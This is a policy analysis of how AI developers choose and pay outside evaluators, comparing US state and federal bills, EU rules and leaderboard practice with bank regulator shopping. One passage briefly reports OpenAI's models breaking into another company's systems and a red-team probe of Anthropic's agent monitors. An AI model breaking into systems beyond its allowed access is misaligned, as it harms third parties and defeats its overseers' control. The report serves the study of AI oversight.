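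The statutory ban might not have stopped Colonial Bank from leaving the OCC in 2008, because the OCC was still drafting its order. But the duty to warn would have put the draft in front of the new regulator, and under the 2009 guidance, that regulator would have been expected to turn the bank away. Vineyard's new regulator would have found it harder to say it did not know about the bank's problems. Neither the guidance nor the law would have stopped Countrywide, which moved while it still looked healthy, and a bank that expects trouble before its examiners do can still leave in time.

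The ban also doesn't cover state banks that switch federal supervisors between the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The agencies say they routinely share information about such moves.

Under the restriction, the banks most likely to be in a dispute with their examiners also lose the "safety valve" that Greenspan valued. To switch regulators, a bank under an unreasonable order needs the consent of the agency that issued the order, and that agency may lose fees if the bank leaves. The restriction seems justified as a way to stop failing banks from escaping supervision, but it gives the current regulator more power whether or not its judgment is sound. We don't know whether the limits have made ratings more accurate, because Rezende's data end too soon to show it.

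## Who chooses and pays the evaluators of AI developers now?

Troubled banks now face limits on changing regulators, but an AI developer that dislikes an outside evaluator can stop inviting it. At the end of 2026, outside testing of the leading models is still mostly voluntary in the United States. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, and a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire government-licensed evaluators. Both follow the developer-pays model, in which the developer selects and pays its evaluator.

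### Voluntary testing

Government institutes, non-profit research groups and commercial firms all test leading models, usually at the developer's invitation. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models under voluntary arrangements. Taxpayers pay for both institutes' work, but the institutes rely on developers for access to unreleased models.

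Government evaluators also answer to politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the center's independence.

Some private evaluators work as paid contractors. METR, a non-profit in California that measures how well models carry out long tasks, has declined payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Even an evaluator that refuses payment may not control what it publishes. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, a condition that did not apply to the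 other reports on its website.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how the forum's members, which are leading AI developers, use outside assessors. A developer's own staff first test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and then whether its safeguards work. The developer may bring in outsiders at either stage and decides how deeply to involve them. It can ask them to check the staff's work, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the staff lack.

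The kind of review a developer requests affects what an evaluator can find. The forum acknowledges that someone who reviews only the design of a test will not catch mistakes in how the staff ran it. A reviewer who reads the developer's safety argument learns how the safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they perform under attack. A developer can therefore limit what outsiders discover by requesting a narrow review, without looking for a lenient evaluator. The forum suggests that a narrow check may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, but the evidence that a model is far from one usually comes from the developer's own tests.

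The forum also says that few organisations can do this work well and that no technical standards exist for it, which makes different evaluators' results hard to compare. Repeating a test can also be much harder than repeating the pollution readings that kept Gujarat's auditors honest. The second evaluator may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and models don't always give the same answer twice.

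### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on developers' own accounts of their risks. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

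In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley says that parts of the European Union's AI Act also generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Cooley contrasts these rules with the Illinois law, which adds outside verification.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027. A developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large.

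Under Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models.

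These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, such as an auditor owning shares in the developer or receiving a bonus for a clean report. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the next year it might not rehire one that displeased it. The Act does not limit how often a developer may change auditors or how long it may keep one. The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice.

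The auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements of section 10, which include following its own published framework. The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework would keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework that covered the required topics.

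The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor gives the finished report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

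A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so that they can find and fix problems early. This is sensible and could make their models safer. A trial audit would also show a developer how strict a particular auditor is before the developer has to publish its first audit report, much as a preliminary rating does for a bond issuer.

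### Connecticut's pilot

A Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot lasting several years. IVOs are private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers. Certification by an IVO would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely from liability, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

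A company in Connecticut would therefore seek certification for its value in a lawsuit, whereas a developer in Illinois hires an auditor to avoid a penalty. As the essay's title suggests, the institute objects to developers choosing and paying the bodies that certify them. California's SB 813 would have given developers stronger protection from liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body, but it failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

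### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI systems with certain high-risk uses. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and document attempts to make them misbehave. The Act does not require these developers to hire an outside evaluator.

Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for large-scale risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without success. The developer selects the evaluator, but the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

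Under the EU AI Act, some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric systems, need approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to check products against EU rules. Providers of most other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as software for screening job applicants, can assess their own systems. A provider that needs a notified body can generally choose any notified body and pays for the assessment. However, a public authority assesses biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

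The Act as adopted in 2024 contains two safeguards against shopping among notified bodies. A provider must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another body, and notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. A provider can still apply to another body after a refusal, but that body should know about the refusal. Developers of general-purpose models face no such rule when they choose an outside evaluator.

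### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026, with sponsors from both parties. It would create two kinds of outside check. The first is an annual audit for developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The audit provision closely follows the wording of the Illinois law, including the rules on financial interests and fees. As in Illinois, the auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The federal government would probably see more than the government does in Illinois, because a developer that redacts a published document would have to send it an unredacted copy.

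The second check applies to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. In addition to the annual audit, they would have to retain a licensed IVO to assess them continuously, including their internal use of models. Unlike the annual auditor, the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Weighing such unlikely events against a model's benefits would leave an IVO much discretion.

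Section 3 gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would propose its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Two IVOs could hold licences while using quite different methods. Applicants would also have to show they were independent of the AI industry, and IVOs would have to report where their money came from.

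Section 4 of the bill bars the annual auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result. But Section 5, which covers IVOs, has no equivalent clause and does not specify who pays them, although the word "retain" implies that the developer does. The Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules would have to fill the gap, so the bill's text alone does not show how independent IVOs would be.

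**Reporting.** An IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back or soften an unfavourable report before the government saw it. The following steps have short deadlines:

1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO how it will carry out any recommended corrections.
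2. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings together with the IVO's opinion. It also publishes its own summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplementary report. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had asked for the reports, could challenge redactions in the public version that they thought excessive.

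The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time, for example to check an IVO's findings or to see whether a developer had made the recommended corrections. This is the provision closest to the repeat readings in Gujarat. The check would be weaker if the original IVO repeated its own work, but the bill does not require a different IVO or specify who would choose one.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO seriously departed from its approved plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. An IVO could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This would give an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing.

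The threat of losing its licence matters more because an IVO would face few other consequences. Section 5 forbids it to knowingly misrepresent its findings, but the section's fines, of up to $1 million a day for each violation, apply only to developers. The IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed, including suits by companies that lost billions of dollars. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

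Section 7 requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what prevents new ones from entering the market. The office would also assess how independent IVOs were of the AI industry and could recommend changes. Its reports might show that developers were favouring lenient IVOs, but only Congress or the Under Secretary could remedy this.

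No clause in the bill limits a developer's freedom to change IVOs. A developer could replace one after a critical report without giving a reason, and could interview several before hiring any. It could not hide a report the IVO had already delivered, and the government would learn the replacement's name from the developer's next submission. The Under Secretary could perhaps restrict switching under a general power to make other necessary rules. Troubled banks face firmer limits when they change regulators, because the old regulator can object.

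The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed in early September that the House had referred the bill to two committees and taken no further action. In late August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to consider amendments and vote on the bill in September. He also wanted to add provisions on keeping models contained, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). On September 16 another sponsor called on House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

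### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the report | Limits on switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Usually the developer | The developer, donors or a government | Depends on the agreement | None |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer in full; state and public with redactions | None |
| EU notified body, for some high-risk systems | Usually the provider | Provider | Provider; authorities on request | No simultaneous applications; bodies share refusals |
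| FRONTIER Act annual audit (proposed) | Developer | Developer | Developer and federal government in full; public with redactions | None |
| FRONTIER Act IVO (proposed) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer, by implication | Developer and federal government at the same time; public with redactions | None |

### Can a developer choose its regulator by moving?

The Illinois law requires any large developer to register if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state, wherever it has its headquarters. To avoid the law, a developer would have to keep its development work out of Illinois and stop offering its models there, whereas a bank can change its charter and keep its customers. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models across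 the country.

Illinois allows one choice that resembles a bank's choice of charter. The state can designate a federal law as equivalent to its own, and a developer may then declare that it will comply with the federal law instead, and may later withdraw that declaration. To qualify, the federal law must require audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires, a condition that California and New York do not impose in their similar provisions. A developer that made this declaration and then broke the federal rules would also violate the Illinois Act, so it would still answer to the Illinois attorney general whichever rules it chose.

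The FRONTIER Act would remove most of the choice between state and federal rules. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about outside audits of catastrophic risk. That would probably end the Illinois audit requirement, although lawyers could argue over whether an existing duty is "new". Connecticut's pilot might survive if certification remained voluntary. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue developers under the federal law. However, a developer could not get different audit rules by moving to another state.

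In the EU, the Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, so a developer cannot get a more lenient supervisor for its model by basing itself in Ireland instead of France. But a provider whose high-risk system must be assessed by a notified body can choose one in another member state and use its certificate throughout the EU.

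## Is there evidence that AI developers select favourable evaluations?

The best-documented case of selection in AI involves a single evaluator, the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which let developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. There is much less evidence that developers who are free to choose their evaluators pick lenient ones.

### Many tries on one leaderboard

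Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). They also sampled live contests from January to March 2025 and found many unreleased models competing under aliases. Meta had 27 of them in March alone, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 over the three months. They found none from academic labs. Developers did not have to publish these models' scores, so they could release the best one and drop the rest.

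The researchers could count Meta's private models but not see their scores, so outsiders don't know how much Meta gained. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation and a small live test. In the test, they entered two identical copies of a model made by the AI company Cohere, then two different versions of another model. The site's operators, now called Arena, replied with a much lower estimate.

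| Estimate | Versions tested | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, simulation, main text | 20 | Best score about 50 points higher |
| Singh and colleagues, simulation, summary of findings | 10 | Best score about 100 points higher |
| Singh and colleagues, live test, identical copies | 2 | 17 points apart |
| Singh and colleagues, live test, different versions | 2 | 38 points apart |
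| Arena | 50 | About 11 points higher after 3,000 votes |

The two simulated figures conflict, because the second would require the versions' scores to be more than twice as spread out as the first does. Arena objected that the researchers had picked the spread and that the spread determines the gain. It also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise.

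That is true, but a developer that publishes only its best result benefits from random variation in scores. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies, so even Arena's figure of 11 points could move a model up a couple of places in that part of the ranking.

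The effect of luck on a model's score fades as new users vote on the released model. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The label does not apply to a developer that tests exactly ten, though the best of ten is also likely to have been lucky.

New votes do not remove real differences between versions. Arena considers these differences a benefit, since private testing helps developers find their best model. But customers benefit only if the developer releases the model that voters liked. According to The Decoder, after users complained, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a Llama 4 chatbot tuned for the leaderboard. The ordinary version scored much worse when Meta submitted it. More votes would not have exposed the problem, because voters did prefer the tuned model.

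The two sides also disagree about whether Arena favours some developers. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew they could test many models privately. Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may do the same if there is capacity, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. If Arena did favour its largest participants, that would be closer to catering, but the evidence is inconclusive.

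Private testing on Arena lets a developer choose among its own attempts with one evaluator, whereas rating shopping involves choosing among evaluators. The nearest equivalent in credit ratings is an issuer that adjusts a bond and goes back to the same agency. An evaluator can end selection among attempts by publishing every score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, but it cannot stop a developer from choosing among several evaluators.

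Selection can also matter less than it seems, because many leaderboard leads could be due to chance even without it. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to distinguish from chance even if its developer had tested nothing else. One of the other three leads would stop being convincing if the developer had privately tried three or more versions. Versions of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes on a test with fixed questions, so Yang and Chen estimate that trying 27 of them would give a developer as much chance of a lucky score as trying 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

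### Evaluators that depend on developers

There is better evidence that evaluators depend on developers than that this dependence makes them lenient. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a developer controls the terms whether it invites an outside evaluator or pays for one. The paper cites reports that developers have withheld details about their models and demanded results on very short deadlines.

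METR, which declines payment from developers, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

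On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Kalkar and colleagues cite Anthropic's September agreement with Accenture as an example of an evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. As DeAngelo argued about large auditors, a firm of Accenture's size may not depend on any one client, but Anthropic still chose the firm.

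METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose such redactions and did so in the report. Nothing in the report suggests that METR softened its conclusions.

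OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four credible but says their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. A company seeking lenient assessors would probably have picked weaker ones. But a company can limit what even good assessors find by restricting their access or requesting a narrow review.

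Relying on others for access or computing power can limit an evaluator even when no fee is paid. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the resources to run them were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue testing without anyone else's approval. But the definition is reasonable, and under it an evaluator that relies on a developer's free computing credits is not fully independent.

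### Developers that fund benchmarks

Developers also help pay for the tests. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks, announced that five AI labs were helping to fund its next one, ARC-AGI-3. It also said that the donors had agreed to its standard testing policy and that their money would not affect scores. The foundation grades models on hidden questions and has recruited a panel of academics to audit the process. These are sensible precautions against catering, and the foundation disclosed the funding before the benchmark was finished.

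Even when grading is honest, a sponsor may learn what a benchmark rewards before its competitors do. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) give FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI helped fund, as the real-world example. They suggest that such funding could buy an advantage or publicly signal commitment, but they have not tested either idea.

### Has a developer dropped a critical evaluator?

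None of these cases involves a developer dropping or replacing an evaluator after a bad result, and two suggest the opposite. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave METR greater access that autumn. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI chose METR again in November.

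These cases are only mildly reassuring. A developer can fix a vulnerability and probably wants to know about it, whereas a finding that it should not release a model would be much more damaging. The OpenAI investigation was also limited, because the evaluators had six days on site and could not query the model involved.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence too, because a developer can replace an evaluator without the public knowing. A bank's change of charter is on the public record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers and evaluators usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer that doesn't invite an evaluator back doesn't have to disclose or explain the decision.

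### A simulation of evaluator capture

Dave and colleagues simulated what might happen if an evaluator depended on developers for its income. Their model has six AI developers and one evaluator, along with customers, investors, a regulator and the press. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. In one version, every organisation follows fixed rules. In the other, language models act as the developers' strategists, the investors and the regulator, while customers still follow rules.

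In the "evaluator capture" condition, the evaluator becomes a company that charges developers for each submission. Developers can submit up to 12 times a round in the rule-based version and 10 in the other, and only the best score counts. Those that pay also get early information about new benchmarks, which removes 70 percent of the error in their estimate of how the benchmark awards credit. Developers with rich parent companies receive extra money for submissions.

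The two versions gave opposite results for market concentration, measured on an index that approaches 0 when there are many small firms and reaches 1 for a monopoly. Capture raised the index by 0.041 on average across 30 rule-based runs, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. In the two language-model runs, capture lowered the index by 0.019 and 0.039. These changes are small compared with the random variation between runs. Three runs with one language model, all without capture and differing only in their random events, gave values from 0.29 to 0.53. The simulation therefore does not reliably show whether capture helps the largest developers.

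Capture also widened the gap between a model's published scores and its customers' satisfaction in both language-model runs. This is the least surprising result, because only the best of several tries counted. One developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety. The researchers think it was well placed to use the extra submissions and early information.

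Dave and colleagues rightly present their results as hypotheses. They chose many of the settings themselves, and made early access valuable enough for its effect to stand out from random variation. They removed the usual delay in reporting scores, which maximised the effect of extra submissions. The language models may repeat familiar stories about business instead of reasoning as real managers would. Researchers cannot check the results against real markets, because nobody can directly observe a developer's true capabilities or its customers' satisfaction.

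The simulation is also of limited use for studying regulator shopping. It has only one evaluator, so developers cannot choose another. That evaluator sells extra tries and information but never changes a score to please a client, so the simulation leaves out catering too.

### What AEF-1 asks for

Outside evaluators have tried to set limits on what they will accept from developers. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to follow up unexpected results and enough time to be thorough. They should control the evaluation's scope and methods and how they present the results.

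AEF-1 also covers pay that depends on the outcome and when evaluators should recuse themselves, according to Dave and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues report that it requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on a developer. Charnock and colleagues describe further conditions that the forum set in 2026 for evaluators who work inside a developer. These evaluators should keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse pay that depends on what they find.

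Such conditions help an evaluator resist pressure after it is hired, and they help readers judge a published report. But AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. A developer could talk to three evaluators and hire the one it expected to be most lenient, and the evaluation could still meet every condition.

Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, want standard contract terms to keep companies from "shopping for favorable auditors". They also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to use competition between evaluators to win concessions on access or publication. They would do less about differences in judgment, since evaluators with identical contracts can still disagree about whether the same model is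 safe.

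## Would licensed, competing AI evaluators repeat the pattern?

When evaluators disagree about whether a model is safe, its developer has a reason to shop for a favorable one. Supporters of licensed evaluators see this variety as an advantage because competition can improve their methods. They believe a government can keep that benefit and prevent a race to the bottom by controlling who may compete.

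### The case for a market in evaluators

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed such a market in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their fuller version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), would have governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the results regulators must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and each regulator would choose its own methods. A company could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator. In theory, it could not find one with lower standards, because every regulator would have to meet the government's goals to keep its licence.

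Hadfield and Clark mainly want to attract investment in ways to control AI. Companies spend far less on this than the billions they spend on making AI more powerful. A firm with a better testing method could raise money and sell its services. Public agencies, by contrast, struggle to recruit top engineers and are badly placed to take financial risks, they argue. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries. If it relaxed its standards to please developers, it might lose its licence in the stricter countries, along with the clients who sell there.

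They apply the idea to the danger that a leading model could help someone make a biological weapon. Government-appointed experts would license testing firms whose methods gave "high confidence" that a model resisted such misuse. The experts would define "high confidence" and make the standard more precise as they learned.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned his version into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes licensed bodies that would test models with their own tools instead of checking a developer's paperwork.

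Supporters hope for a "race to the top", the phrase used in *Private Governance*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Hadfield and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman. Insurers' credit ratings offer a precedent, since S&P attracted strong insurers by being stricter than the established agency. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* suggests there was room for a newcomer because an agency without competitors puts firms of differing quality into the same grade. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards might likewise want a strict evaluator, if its customers could tell which evaluators were strict.

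### What would licensing add?

The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would select and pay the evaluators, giving them a financial reason to keep developers happy. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat, but argue that rating agencies failed before 2008 because the law shielded them from liability for their errors and no government body formally oversaw them. They draw a similar lesson from Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, since the US aviation regulator had far too little money to supervise Boeing properly. Licensing would provide the missing oversight if governments were willing to fund it.

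Licensed, competing evaluators would improve on current practice. On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord in which large AI companies agreed to bring in outside assessors. The accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, the accord does have this gap.

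But licensing alone has failed before. Gujarat certified its pollution auditors and could strike them off, yet many still filed false readings. A licence protects the public only if the licensor can recognise a lax evaluator and is willing to act against it.

A lax evaluator is easier to recognise when failures are common. Self-driving cars have enough accidents for a government to compare regulators by their results, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a lax evaluator leaves each of its five clients with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a strict one leaves each of its five with a 0.1 percent chance. After ten years, the strict evaluator has a 95 percent chance of a clean record, but the lax one has a 60 percent chance. The licensor would therefore have to judge the evaluators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that governments hoped to get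 from the market.

Acting against lenient evaluators can also be difficult. In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state insurance regulators, published research suggesting that private credit ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than public ones. It retracted the paper after a backlash from investment groups and new rating agencies, according to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*. A licensor that wanted to remove a popular evaluator could expect similar pressure from developers. If only three evaluators held licences, it might also hesitate to revoke one evaluator's licence because the other two could not take on all the work.

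Hadfield and Clark expect evaluators to expose competitors that cheat. Rating agencies had the same incentive before 2008, but in the market for CDOs they tended to match each other's leniency. The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed evaluators from most lawsuits, and Hadfield and Clark list such protection as one of the two defects they blame for the rating agencies' failure.

Their proposal makes more sense for industries with many companies. They imagine a government watching five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Frontier AI may have no more developers than evaluators, so supervising the evaluators instead would save the government little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), therefore wants the government to examine each developer itself, with private evaluators as a possible supplement.

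Some defenders of the market concede part of this. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and it says a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. In Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman also accept that private governance cannot replace what only a government can do.

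### How AI evaluation compares with banking and ratings

Even with a competent licensor, how tempted developers are to shop for an evaluator depends on the market. The table compares AI evaluation with the financial cases on six conditions.

| Condition | Banks and credit ratings | AI evaluation | Shopping or catering, compared with finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Thousands of banks and issuers, some very large | Probably a handful of leading developers | More likely |
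| Time until a wrong verdict comes to light | Usually a few years | Days for many ordinary flaws; perhaps never for catastrophic risks | Less likely for ordinary flaws, more likely for catastrophic risks |
| Whether readers can judge quality | Partly | Hardly, apart from officials who see full reports | More likely |
| Legal benefit of a good verdict | Often large | Small so far, but may grow | Less likely now, similar if certificates limit liability |
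| Need for the client's cooperation | Limited for bank examiners and for ratings of ordinary bonds | Very high | More likely |
| Disagreement among experts | Low for ordinary bonds, higher for complex ones | Probably high for catastrophic risks | More likely than for ordinary bonds |

Hadfield and Clark warn that a competitive market is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. Even five developers of equal size would each supply 20 percent of the evaluators' combined income, a larger share than the OTS got from Washington Mutual. An evaluator with two equal clients would depend on each for half its fees. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that such dependence can influence judgments, because agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. A large accounting firm working as an evaluator would depend less on AI developers. Having so few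 developers would also make it easier for officials to notice when one changed evaluators.

Users and hackers start probing a model as soon as a developer releases it, and may quickly find a weakness that an evaluator missed. Credit ratings have no equally fast test. But even a clear failure may not prove the evaluator wrong, because the developer may have changed the model since the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A lenient evaluator could therefore often claim that its verdict was right at the time.

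Bond investors could at least see how many ratings a security had, and they demanded higher yields when there was only one. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that outsiders have no independent way to tell an AI company with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre practices. The heavy redactions in some published evaluations are consistent with this opinion. Business customers can test whether a model is reliable at their own tasks, but not whether it would help a terrorist. The people a catastrophe would harm may never have bought anything from the developer, so they cannot protect themselves by paying less.

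A certificate that limits a developer's liability could be valuable even if nobody believed it, like a third credit rating that lifts a bond into investment grade. An early version of California's SB 813 offered certified developers protection from all tort claims over misuse of their systems, according to The Dispatch. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a revised plan that protects them only from "certain levels" of liability. The Institute for Law & AI says the bill failed, but Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported in September that California had passed it.

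The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Most evaluations of leading models don't yet earn developers any legal benefit, which may partly explain why there is so little evidence of developers seeking lenient evaluators. Their behaviour could therefore change once certificates became valuable.

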